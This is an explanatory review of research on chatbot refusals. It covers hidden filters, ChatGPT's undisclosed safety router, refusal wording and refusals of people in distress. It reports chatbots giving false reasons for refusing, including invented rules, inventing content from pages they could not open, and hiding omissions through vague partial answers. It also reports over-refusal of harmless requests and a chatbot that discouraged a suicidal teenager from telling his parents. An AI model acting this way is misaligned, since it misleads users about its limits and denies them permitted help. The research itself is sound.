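Someone who has seen a swear filter in a game might naturally guess that a chatbot uses a list of banned words. Many people also imagine chatbots as more rigid than they are. In a survey described in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, 45% of respondents thought that AI looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% knew that it predicts words from learned patterns. People who believe in the database may well assume that the AI also follows a fixed set of written rules.

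### Are there trigger words and a separate censor?

Separate filters certainly exist, since seven of the 14 policies mentioned them, but it is harder to tell how many of the refusals people see come from these filters.

One approach is to send the same text to a model through the chatbot's public website and through the interface for programmers, which often has fewer additions from the company. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini and ChatGPT this way with 100 sensitive statements during one week in October 2025. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge the replies and found moderation in 18% of website replies from each chatbot, compared with 9% of Gemini's replies and 13% of ChatGPT's through the developer interface. Neither company had disclosed a difference.

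The direction of this result is more believable than its size. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on only about half of the comparisons. A second program, trained to recognize censored replies, also found more moderation on the websites, but put the rates at 82% and 58%. Each statement also went through each route only once, and ChatGPT's gap is just five replies in 100, so it could be chance. If the gap is real, it could come from an extra filter or from hidden instructions that the company gives the model on its website.

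Models also refuse requests without any separate filter. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content moderation, tested 10 models from six companies through developer interfaces, with the cloud hosts' additional filters switched off. It asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in 10 places. The models refused 14% of these requests about places that tolerate such criticism and 34% of those about places that punish it.

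A single name could determine whether the model complied. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer criticizing Donald Trump in all five attempts, but did not write one criticizing Xi Jinping in any. Users who blame particular words are therefore partly right, even where no list of banned words exists, because a model learns during training to associate some names and topics with refusal.

The right workaround depends on whether the system uses a list of banned words. If a tool blocks the word "headshot", asking for a "portrait" solves the problem. If a model refuses because of what the whole request means, a synonym won't change that meaning, and a novelist would do better to explain that the scene is fiction. The word-list theory probably works best for image tools that do block words, and misleads people who apply it to chatbots.

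### Asking the chatbot for the reason

The ChatGPT user who thought the chatbot invents its reasons was also partly right. Researchers can check a stated reason only when they know the real one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) has many such cases, drawn from public logs from 2023 and 2024 of a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The chatbot could only read and write text, and could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

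The researchers identified 450 conversations, out of 11,429 involving the programming language Python, in which a user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do. In 138 of these (30.7%), the chatbot said it was unable to do something. The researchers counted such statements by searching for phrases like "I cannot", so the true share is probably higher.

Some of the chatbot's reasons for refusing were wrong. One user wanted help collecting data from a website. The chatbot refused, saying this was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", when the real obstacle was that it had no internet access. A user who believed this explanation might have argued about ethics or invented a better purpose, and neither would have helped. Other users in the study pasted in the text they wanted it to read. In another conversation, the chatbot asked for two files as attachments, then said it couldn't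 receive files when the user asked how to attach them.

O'Brien and colleagues don't report how often the reasons were wrong, and the models they studied are now old. But the Oversight Board found the same problem in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it was willing to write one against Trump or King Charles. The Board found no sign of such a rule, and it warns that a model's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable. A user who believes the explanation gets a false theory of the rules from the chatbot itself.

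### ChatGPT's hidden switch

In September 2025, ChatGPT users came to suspect that another model was answering some of their messages, and they were right.

OpenAI had announced something like it in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025. The company said it would soon route "some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they reply.

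On 27 September, users reported that the switching had begun. They had found the name of an unfamiliar model, "gpt-5-chat-safety", in technical data sent with ChatGPT's replies. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025), Turley said ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

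The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress, and that ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models. TechRadar reported that subscribers couldn't turn this switching off. Users still get a reply when they are routed, so routing isn't a refusal, but someone who had chosen one model was now getting answers from a stricter one.

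One user, Lex (2025), ran tests and examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. A plain instruction to distil the last reply stayed with GPT-5, but the same instruction went to the safety model when Lex first wrote "That's amazing, Nexus", using a pet name for the chatbot. This was a better test than most users can manage, because the technical data showed which model had replied and Lex didn't have to guess from its tone.

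Lex went beyond the evidence, though, in calling the case "irrefutable" and deciding that the system was policing any personal or emotional message. One pair of messages can't show that, since the earlier conversation may also have affected the outcome. The exchanges do make it likely that the system also switched some messages that showed no sign of distress.

Users can also notice that a model has changed but misidentify the change. After GPT-5 replaced the popular GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model, thousands of people protested online, many saying that the new model had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o and two small later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each run five times. Across 2,100 scored replies, empathy did not change. The full GPT-5 was not tested and might have scored differently.

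A new model can also give new reasons for refusing. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals were about the length of the material, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 cited content policy far more often. This difference doesn't prove that the rules changed, though a user who switched from one model to the other could easily conclude that OpenAI had tightened them.

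### Punished accounts and company motives

Companies do penalize accounts. Three of the 14 policies that Gao and colleagues read mentioned warnings to users who ask for prohibited content, and five tied penalties such as suspension to what a user tries to generate. Users' belief in a hidden "ban" counter is therefore reasonable, though nobody outside the companies knows how they count violations.

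Some users suspect that a chatbot becomes stricter with people who have misbehaved. One wrote that ChatGPT always quit on friends who "constantly try to break it" but allowed 95% of the user's own attempts. The friends were probably asking for worse things, which would explain the difference even if ChatGPT kept no record of their past behavior. A fair test would repeatedly send identical requests from an account with warnings and one without. None of the studies here did this. Lipphardt and colleagues, for instance, cleared their browser between questions so that earlier ones wouldn't affect the results.

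The novelist may also feel punished when a filter keeps reacting to an old message in the conversation, but the reactions stop when she starts a new chat.

Theories about motives are the hardest to check. The user who complained of "personal bias" had found that ChatGPT's image generator rejected the names Elon Musk and Joe Rogan but accepted those of other famous people. The Oversight Board confirmed that models can treat names very unevenly, but it couldn't determine the cause. Biased training data, later training and deliberate restrictions could all produce the same pattern. The unevenness also varied a great deal between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical flyers and poems, and GPT-5.2 refused about as often for tolerant places as for repressive ones.

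Some replies encourage users to suspect that a company is protecting itself from lawsuits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* recorded four kinds of reason for refusing, including legal risk, though its researchers doubted that the Wikipedia content in question posed much legal danger. But such reasons reveal little about the company's motives.

### Why a useless change can seem to work

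The users who blamed luck were partly right, and luck also helps explain why others keep believing their own theories. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each under varying settings. Depending on the model, the decision to comply or refuse changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, and decisions were least consistent for borderline requests. Larger commercial models are inconsistent too. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer criticizing Japan's then prime minister in three of five identical attempts.

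Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain murder scene half the time, at random, whatever the wording. Of 800 novelists who ask for the scene, 400 are refused. All 400 replace "stabbed" with "attacked" and try again, and 200 get their scene. The other 200 change something else, and 100 succeed. Another 50 succeed after a third change. By then, 350 of the 400 have made a change that seemed to work, though none of the changes had any effect.

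The comparison misleads them because they change the wording only after a refusal. The 400 novelists who got the scene on the first attempt had no reason to change the wording. For the rest, the original wording has failed every time so far and the new wording succeeds half the time, so any change looks like an improvement.

The novelist could find out by sending her original request again, unchanged. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many people wouldn't think of doing this. In the study, 20 students used Microsoft's Copilot to look things up and plan a trip. They felt that different wording would get a different answer, but many believed that repeating a question later would get the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. Someone who believes both will credit the new wording for any success.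 The study wasn't about refusals, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

The students learned their methods through trial and error and from friends and social media. None mentioned using the company's own guidance. Some made their prompts as detailed as possible, while others kept them short. When Copilot didn't give them what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording, which gave them another reason to keep adjusting it.

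Even careful users can be misled, because a reliable test takes more attempts than most people have the patience for. If the novelist sends the old wording five times and the new wording five times, a useless change will come out ahead 38% of the time. On a forum, half of the people who try her tip once will see it succeed, and their replies will look like confirmation. The effect is weaker for requests that a chatbot almost always refuses. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds by chance, a useless tip will fail for most people who try it, although a large forum will still have a few who insist it works.

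### Refusals that go unnoticed

Users are even less likely to correct a theory when they can't see that anything went wrong. In the programming logs, the chatbot told users it couldn't do something in 62.9% of the conversations where they expected an image or another non-text result, but in only 25.3% of those where they expected it to use the internet. Sometimes it responded as if it had read a page and listed "key points" that the page didn't contain.

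O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses to roughly identify returning users. Of those who expected internet access, 18% made the same assumption in more than one conversation. Nobody who expected images did. Users may have stopped expecting images once they didn't get one, while invented summaries let others keep believing the AI had internet access. Or, as the researchers point out, people who didn't get their image may simply have taken the task elsewhere.

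Refusals can be just as hard to spot. When the Oversight Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, some models argued both sides without answering. When it asked for a satirical poem about a leader, some wrote a poem with no criticism in it. The Board counted these replies as refusals because it knew exactly what it had asked for and could compare answers across models and countries. An ordinary user who gets one uncritical poem has no other answers to compare it with.

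Some of the Reddit users also complained that their stories came back plain or relentlessly positive, even when nothing in them broke the rules. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to training that pushes models toward widely accepted opinions, and don't count it as content moderation.

Gao and colleagues recommend that companies tell users at which stage a block occurred and which rule it may have involved, and that they publish any list of banned words. A public list would also help people who mean harm avoid those words. Naming the stage and the rule reveals less, and would have saved some guesswork for the user who rewrote a message ten times.

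## How the wording of a refusal changes the response

Gao and colleagues want companies to tell users more about why a tool blocked a request. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether this would help by giving people the same request and changing only the reply. They have mostly found that people dislike a bare "I can't help with that" more than any other way of saying no.

Developers need to know how a refusal affects users' trust and behavior, as well as whether users like it. If a chatbot politely declines the novelist's request for a murder scene, she may like the reply better than a curt one. She may also trust the chatbot's other answers more, and she may explain that the scene is fiction or stay when she would have left. These effects don't have to occur together, since she could like the refusal and still open a rival chatbot a minute later. The experiments measured liking closely,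 trust a little, and behavior hardly at all.

### Four ways of saying no

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge four styles of denial. The brief style gave no reason, the factual style explained the limitation, the opinionated style argued that the request was inappropriate, and the diverting style pointed the user towards something else. In one study the model lacked the technical ability to do what the user wanted, and in the other a policy prevented it.

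Participants found the brief denials the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting ones. Because the studies covered technical limits as well as policies, the dislike of brief denials probably has little to do with safety rules themselves. Every reply in the comparison was a denial, so the studies didn't measure how people would rate a partial answer.

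### Five replies to the same question

Zheng and colleagues included partial and full answers in their study. They recruited 480 adults in the United States through Prolific and gave each person eight questions to ask a chatbot, two in each of four areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants acted out an assigned motive for each question, four harmless and four harmful in total. For example, someone asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone might be helping a relative get back family photos or might want to expose another person's private conversations, but the question was worded the same way in both cases.

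GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance. A full answer did everything the question asked. A flat refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information without mentioning that anything was missing. Each participant saw four full answers and one of each of the other kinds. The chatbot fully answered only the harmless requests for some participants and only the harmful ones for the rest.

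Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales right after reading it, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower each kind of reply scored than a full answer.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
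| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance reduced goodwill less than half as much as a flat refusal did on every scale. Giving a reason for a refusal improved satisfaction much less than partial compliance did, presumably because people still hadn't got what they asked for.

Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent about what it disclosed than a refusal that explained itself, even though Zheng and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to make the partial replies vague or incomplete without saying so. The ratings measured how open a reply seemed, so a reply that hides a restriction well can score highly. A novelist who receives a bland murder scene might also rate the chatbot as transparent if she doesn't realize it held back.

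### Harmless and harmful motives

The kind of reply accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's motive accounted for only 0.04%. Even participants playing someone with a harmful purpose rated a full answer about 1.7 points more appropriate than a flat refusal.

Zheng and colleagues find this worrying, and suggest that what models do shapes what people believe models should do. A simpler explanation is that refusing some of the study's questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", looks silly whatever the asker intends. Participants may also have slipped out of their roles, which the researchers had no way to check.

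The paper also reports that people playing users with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals, especially partial compliance. I doubt this finding because it comes from a regression with separate terms for the motive, the kind of reply, and whether the chatbot responded as it should have. The first two determine the third, so the regression can't separate their effects.

Adding the published coefficients gives average ratings that don't have this problem. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, satisfaction with partial compliance was 1.56 points lower when the motive was harmless and 1.58 points lower when it was harmful. For flat refusals, the drops were 3.94 and 3.28 points. On these figures, people playing a harmful role were about as satisfied with a partial answer as people playing a harmless one, and minded a flat refusal slightly less.

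### Is the preferred reply also the safer one?

Zheng and colleagues' experiment supports their claim that partial compliance keeps users happy, but not that it keeps them safe. They screened every reply for harmful content, including the full answers, so the partial answers had no dangerous details to leave out. Whether a vague answer is safe depends on which details it omits, and judging that requires knowledge of the subject. Reviewers in OpenAI's test of safe-completions did rate safety, so that test is better evidence on this question.

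A general answer that satisfies someone with harmful motives can prevent harm if they stop looking instead of turning to another source. But someone who notices what's missing can stay and ask for the details one at a time. Participants with harmful motives were about as willing to use the chatbot again after a partial answer as those with harmless motives. Their ratings don't show whether they would have stopped looking or asked for the missing details.

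Vague answers also leave honest users less informed than flat refusals do. Someone trying to rescue a relative's photos would find a refusal annoying, but would learn from it that their request needs explaining, which they wouldn't learn from a vague paragraph about data recovery.

### What models do and what training rewards

Zheng and colleagues also tested how nine models of the time replied when not told which strategy to use. They sent 45 harmless-looking questions of their own and 440 harmful-looking ones from another collection, asking each with no motive, with a harmless motive and with a harmful motive, and used GPT-4o to sort the replies. The models often answered a harmless-looking question when the motive was harmless and refused it in various ways when it wasn't. OpenAI's GPT-4 models refused flatly most often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. Partial compliance, the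 approach people liked best, was less common than the other ways of withholding an answer.

Part of the reason may be training. Developers often train a chatbot to produce replies that score well with a reward model, a second program that rates them. Zheng and colleagues scored the five kinds of reply using five published reward models and GPT-4o acting as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals. When the motive was harmful, several scorers ranked the flat refusal first, though people liked it least. The scorers also disagreed with one another. For the harmful-looking questions, two ranked a full answer highest whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

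A score that differs from users' preferences isn't always wrong. When someone says they plan to commit fraud, a developer may well want a flat refusal. Low scores for partial compliance are harder to defend when the motive is harmless or unknown. The companies' own reward models are private and may score replies differently. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on different scores to see whether its refusals would change, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

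Newer models are more likely to explain a refusal or offer other help instead of giving a flat no. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, 39% of refusals gave some safer information or help, and 55% offered to help with something else. GPT-4o, one of the older models they tested, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, compared with 23% across all 16 models. In Zheng and colleagues' ratings, explaining and redirecting both scored higher than a flat refusal but far lower than partial compliance.

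### Fewer apologies, but still a moral judgment

Refusals have also changed in tone. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they typically opened with an apology and then gave users moral advice about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. None of the 16 models hedged a refusal. Refusals still include moral judgment, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason for 92% of its refusals.

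Even a sympathetic refusal can come across as a judgment of the user. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered a request for violent instructions by encouraging the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues classify this as empathy but point out that it also treats the user as disturbed. A crime writer might well take offense, and the effect could be worse for someone already in distress.

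Li and colleagues suspect that such replies provoke people into contesting the refusal. That's a reasonable guess, but they and Zappavigna studied only what chatbots wrote and didn't ask users how they reacted.

### Twenty-two writers and a chatbot told to refuse

For *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) questioned creative writers who use AI. Some writers worry about relying too much on AI, and the researchers wanted to know whether a refusal could make writers stop and consider whether they needed it. So they instructed GPT-4o to refuse ordinary requests, such as turning two paragraphs into outlines for a story.

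In mid-2025, 22 writers aged 20 to 33 each brought three requests from their own work, one for planning, one for drafting and one for revising. Each writer read at least 18 refusals. In every refusal, the chatbot argued that the request was an inappropriate use of AI, said that an AI lacked the abilities a human would bring to the task, and suggested three alternatives. The tone could be plain, humorous, romantic, inspirational or harshly critical. In one version, the chatbot asked about the writer's motivation before refusing.

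The writers disagreed about most of the refusals' wording. Some who saw the chatbot as a tool heard the moral argument as "scolding", while others who wanted a collaborator found it "caring". A few liked the harsh criticism, and one said it could make them "want to take up the challenge". Some found the question about motivation useful, but another said they might not have a motivation they could put into words. The writers agreed more on the content and wanted both an explanation and alternatives.

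Writers' reactions to refusals also depended on the task and the timing. They minded refusals less for work they considered creative, such as finding new ideas, than for looking up facts or fixing grammar. One writer preferred not to be refused at the start, when ideas are still unclear, because they might "give up easier". Another, who already knew what to write, said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment. Average ratings like those Zheng and colleagues collected can't show such differences, and the wording that does best on average may still irritate many people.

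Some writers said the refusals had changed their plans. One had been ready to edit whatever the AI produced but decided to look for other sources first. Qin and colleagues count this as accepting a refusal, which they define as being willing to reflect on how one uses AI instead of getting around the refusal, for example by using another AI system.

I don't expect this to carry over easily to everyday use. The writers were talking to a researcher in a recorded session, and the chatbot had responded normally to the same requests before the refusals began. A writer at home with a deadline and no answer has a much stronger reason to try another chatbot. These writers had also just seen that the chatbot's "I can't assist with that" was untrue.

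### A wrong answer or no answer

People usually get refusals among ordinary answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, recreated this with 599 US adults, who each read replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group got an answer to every question. The other four groups got either two or four refusals, with or without a reason, placed at random among the answers. In every group, half of the answers were false.

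In these "cannot" refusals, the AI said it was unable to answer. If it gave a reason, it was that it had found too little or conflicting information. None of the refusals judged the user, so people might react more strongly to repeated refusals on moral grounds.

On a five-point scale, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. Nahar and colleagues stress that participants also rated the false answers as less accurate, but the reported averages imply that these still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.9 for true ones. Many people probably believed many of the false answers, so the results don't prove that people would choose an answer they knew to be wrong over no answer.

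Giving reasons for refusals helped only when refusals were rare. When people met two refusals, reasons raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for refusing too often. However, the study used only two stock reasons, so people who met four refusals read each reason twice. The repeated wording may have annoyed them as much as the number of refusals did.

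The refusals had no measurable effect on trust in the other answers, which people rated as equally accurate in all five groups. Overall ratings of the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness didn't differ either. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals, almost exactly the drop to expect if people disliked those two replies and felt the same about the rest. Because the order was random, the researchers couldn't tell whether a refusal affected how people judged the next answer.

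Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users trust a system's answers more when it admits that it doesn't know others, and conclude that users don't automatically recognize caution as good judgment. But half of the remaining answers were still false, so participants had no reason to trust them more. A system that held back its weakest answers would be right more often when it did reply, and people might notice this after using it for a while.

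People with a strong need for closure, meaning that they dislike uncertainty, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. If a developer made its chatbot guess more often to please these users, they would get more wrong answers and be less likely than other users to notice them.

### What people do next

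None of these studies recorded whether people rephrased a request, gave up or went elsewhere after a refusal. Wester, Zheng, Nahar and their colleagues collected ratings, and Qin and colleagues relied on interviews. The rating closest to a measure of behavior was whether people would use the chatbot again.

The results on future use seem to conflict. A flat refusal lowered ratings by almost three points out of seven in Zheng and colleagues' study, while Nahar and colleagues' overall rating, which included future use, barely changed. The timing probably explains much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues asked after each reply, while Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 replies, at least 14 of which were answers. A flat refusal can put someone off in the moment without changing their opinion of a product that usually answers.

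Stated intentions are weak evidence of what users do after a refusal. The people giving ratings had no task of their own to finish, so a refusal didn't hold them up or give them a reason to switch. Kireyev's chat logs record real behavior, but that study compared refusals with answers, regardless of how the refusals were worded. Refusals also do badly in blind votes between chatbots, but those votes show which reply people chose, not what they did afterwards.

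A developer could measure the effect of wording by randomly varying it in real refusals and counting how many users add honest context, escalate, complain, leave, or return the following week. The wording that users like best might not do best on all of these measures. Partial compliance, for example, would probably bring fewer complaints, partly because many users wouldn't notice it. The developer would then lose some of the reports that could help it identify which restrictions are wrong.

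## When a person in distress is refused

The people who rated refusals in those experiments had little at stake. Someone who opens a chatbot because they feel hopeless has far more at stake, and a refusal may come when they are most vulnerable. A chatbot that keeps talking can also do harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

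Chatbots usually respond to disclosures of distress with a referral, meaning advice to contact a doctor, a crisis line or a trusted person. A referral is a refusal if it replaces the conversation, however kindly the chatbot words it, but not if the chatbot gives a crisis number and continues the conversation.

### What 53 people thought of refusals

To study these refusals, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers, in August 2025. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while looking for support. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

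In the survey, both groups read short accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, people on average expected a refusal to be slightly harmful in the first minutes or hours (3.49) and about neutral over days or longer (4.07).

Samples this small can't establish much. Individual ratings varied widely, and if each participant counts as one rating, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about a point either way, more than twice the gap. The groups also rated different accounts, because users got ones that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals got a random selection. Tang and colleagues had based the accounts on 11 news articles and seven social media posts, most of them about bad experiences. The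 long-term figure is a guess about a stranger in a written account, since nobody followed a real person for weeks. And because the participants volunteered, 13 out of 32 is weak evidence of how common refusals are.

The interviews are more useful because they show how a refusal goes wrong and what people do about it. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five stages: what the person expected, what set off the refusal, how the chatbot worded it, where it sent the person for help, and what happened afterwards.

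### Expecting a friend

One man had read newspaper articles about people who befriended chatbots, and everyone he knew told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. When it declined to discuss something, he was furious: "how dare you? You're my friend". A woman with a disability talked to a chatbot to save her energy for the people she could see. She said that without it she would be "more alone and more sad".

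The professionals worried about such expectations. Therapists and patients have rules for their relationship, worked out over decades and partly in response to abuse, while chatbot users have to make up their own. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before anyone confides in them. One professional said she tells every patient in advance that she will have to act if she fears they are about to kill themselves. Another wanted something like a medicine label that listed signs that the chatbot was starting to do harm.

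### Being misread

Several users felt the chatbot had misunderstood them. A man over 65 remarked that a single drink now made him tired, though several hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side, and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT said, "I can't break curses for you." Neither user had asked for what the chatbot declined to do, so both refusals look mistaken.

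A clinician would have asked a question first. One therapist who read about a user asking where to find methamphetamine understood why a chatbot would disengage, but in her own practice she would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. The answer might be that a landlord would accept it in place of rent. When someone has suicidal thoughts, clinicians ask whether the person has a plan, the means and the intention to carry it out, and they step up their response with each yes. Users also wanted chatbots to ask a question before refusing. A question could let a dishonest user invent a better story, but the man with the drink would have needed to write only one short reply.

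### Learning to spot the stock phrases

Users described hard refusals as shaming. The woman with a disability "felt shame" the first time a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. Soft refusals were gentler but harder to detect. With practice, she learned to recognize the "boilerplate language" inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She called it camouflage and said it "pollutes the voice" of something that was supposed to support her. She came to prefer hard refusals because they at least showed her that something she had written had triggered the system.

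The participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, who liked flat refusals least, were judging single replies. This woman was trying to tell whether a companion she talked to every day was still speaking in its usual way, so she valued a clear signal more than a gentle tone. But she is only one person, and newer users may well feel differently, as she said herself.

She also liked the wording used by Replika, a companion app, which apologizes and says that it is still learning how to talk about the topic. This blames the system rather than the user, but it can mislead. If the company has decided that the topic is off limits, the app isn't learning to discuss it, and a user who believes the message may keep trying. Another user suggested wording that avoids this problem, in which the chatbot says that it makes mistakes and doesn't want the person to be hurt by them.

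### Referral or abandonment?

The sharpest disagreement was over referrals. Users complained that the advice was obvious, useless or frightening. The man who had mentioned his drink knew he could see a doctor and felt "infantilized". The woman with a disability thought it was insensitive to suggest a walk outside, and she was afraid to call 988, the US crisis line, because police might come to her door. Tang and colleagues confirm that US crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send police if they judge the danger imminent. Many people had also turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get professional care or didn't trust it, and a referral sent them back to that care.

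*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a refusal meant to prevent physical harm feels like rejection and leaves a distressed person isolated, which may increase the physical danger. It calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The paper's interviews support the claim that refusal feels like rejection, but they don't show that feeling rejected puts people in more danger, because they provide no evidence about what happened to people afterwards.

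The professionals understood the complaint. One said that when a chatbot merely gives a crisis number, people could feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". They still generally favored referral, because their ethical codes begin with doing no harm and a chatbot can't observe the person or reliably predict how they will take its words. One professional reasoned that a person might read a referral as rejection but might misread any other reply too, so the safest default was to send them to a human.

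The two groups were partly talking about different situations. The professionals had crises in mind, while the angriest users were describing a comment about alcohol or a question about prayer. Even if a chatbot is right to refer someone who talks of suicide, it can be wrong to refer someone who mentions feeling tired after a drink. In a real crisis, the professionals' case seems stronger. The man who had been furious with ChatGPT later decided that it "did the right thing" by telling him to seek assistance, and wished he had listened sooner. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, and the same advice is much less useful to someone with nowhere to go.

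Some professionals suggested ways to make referrals feel less like a dismissal. The chatbot could look up services near the person, or ask whether they would rather phone or text a crisis line. That choice reminds people that they still have some control and gets them thinking about making contact.

Companies may have little incentive to go this far. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues fear that such laws encourage standard replies that protect the company in court, whether or not they suit the person reading them.

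### After the refusal

Some users came to accept the refusal. One told himself that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", though he still felt that nobody could help him. The user with the question about prayer switched to Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but could at least guide her "somehow". If ChatGPT was wrong to refuse her, switching got her some of the help she should have had from it. But a user in danger who switches might end up with a chatbot that handles a crisis worse.

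Therapists upset people too. One professional described clients who felt betrayed when the police had to be called, and who vowed never to confide again. A therapist can spend the next sessions rebuilding that trust. The professionals saw no equivalent in chatbots, and Tang and colleagues found that current designs give little guidance on what a chatbot should do when a user pushes back.

### Would a filter stop a therapy session?

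A frank conversation about suicide or abuse contains many of the words a safety filter might look for, so a filter may be the cause when a supportive chat suddenly breaks off. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*. They ran 258 transcripts of counseling by humans, 154 of them good and 104 poor, through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta five times each.

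OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the material and Google's 1%. Meta's flagged 28%, but about 90% of those flags came from a category called "Specialized Advice", which treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. Counselors regularly give advice, so this filter would flag much of their work. The man whose chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice had run into a similar rule, though nobody knows whether a filter or the model applied it.

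The filters were much worse at finding harmful counseling. Measured against human labels, OpenAI's filter caught 9% of the toxic or inappropriate responses, Google's 3% and Meta's 34%. The paper's accuracy scores imply that Meta's filter also flagged about a third of the acceptable responses, so it could barely tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues then trained a small model for the task, and it caught 51% of the toxic or inappropriate responses.

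These results make it less likely that standard filters cause most of the interruptions users describe. They don't settle the question, because companies may use other filters in their own apps, and the test didn't cover the refusals that developers train into chatbots. They do show that a conversation can pass a filter without being safe, so someone receiving bad advice might never see a warning.

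### When the person says no

A referral helps only if the person takes it up, and many people don't. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then asked to change the subject and chatted about medieval history.

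Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the chatbot's first reply. In 698 conversations (27%), the chatbot was still recommending outside help after the tenth "no". In the other 1,852, it at some point answered a "no" without a referral. The average number of times a chatbot repeated its referral after a "no" ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, and eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations. The companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

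| What the user disclosed | Average number of times the chatbot held out (maximum 10) | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to be dead | 3.01 | 40% |
| Thoughts of suicide | 3.30 | 53% |
| An intention to act | 4.27 | 68% |

The chatbots responded more strongly to more serious disclosures, mostly by bringing up the referral again later. But how long they kept refusing depended much more on the chatbot than on how much danger the user seemed to be in.

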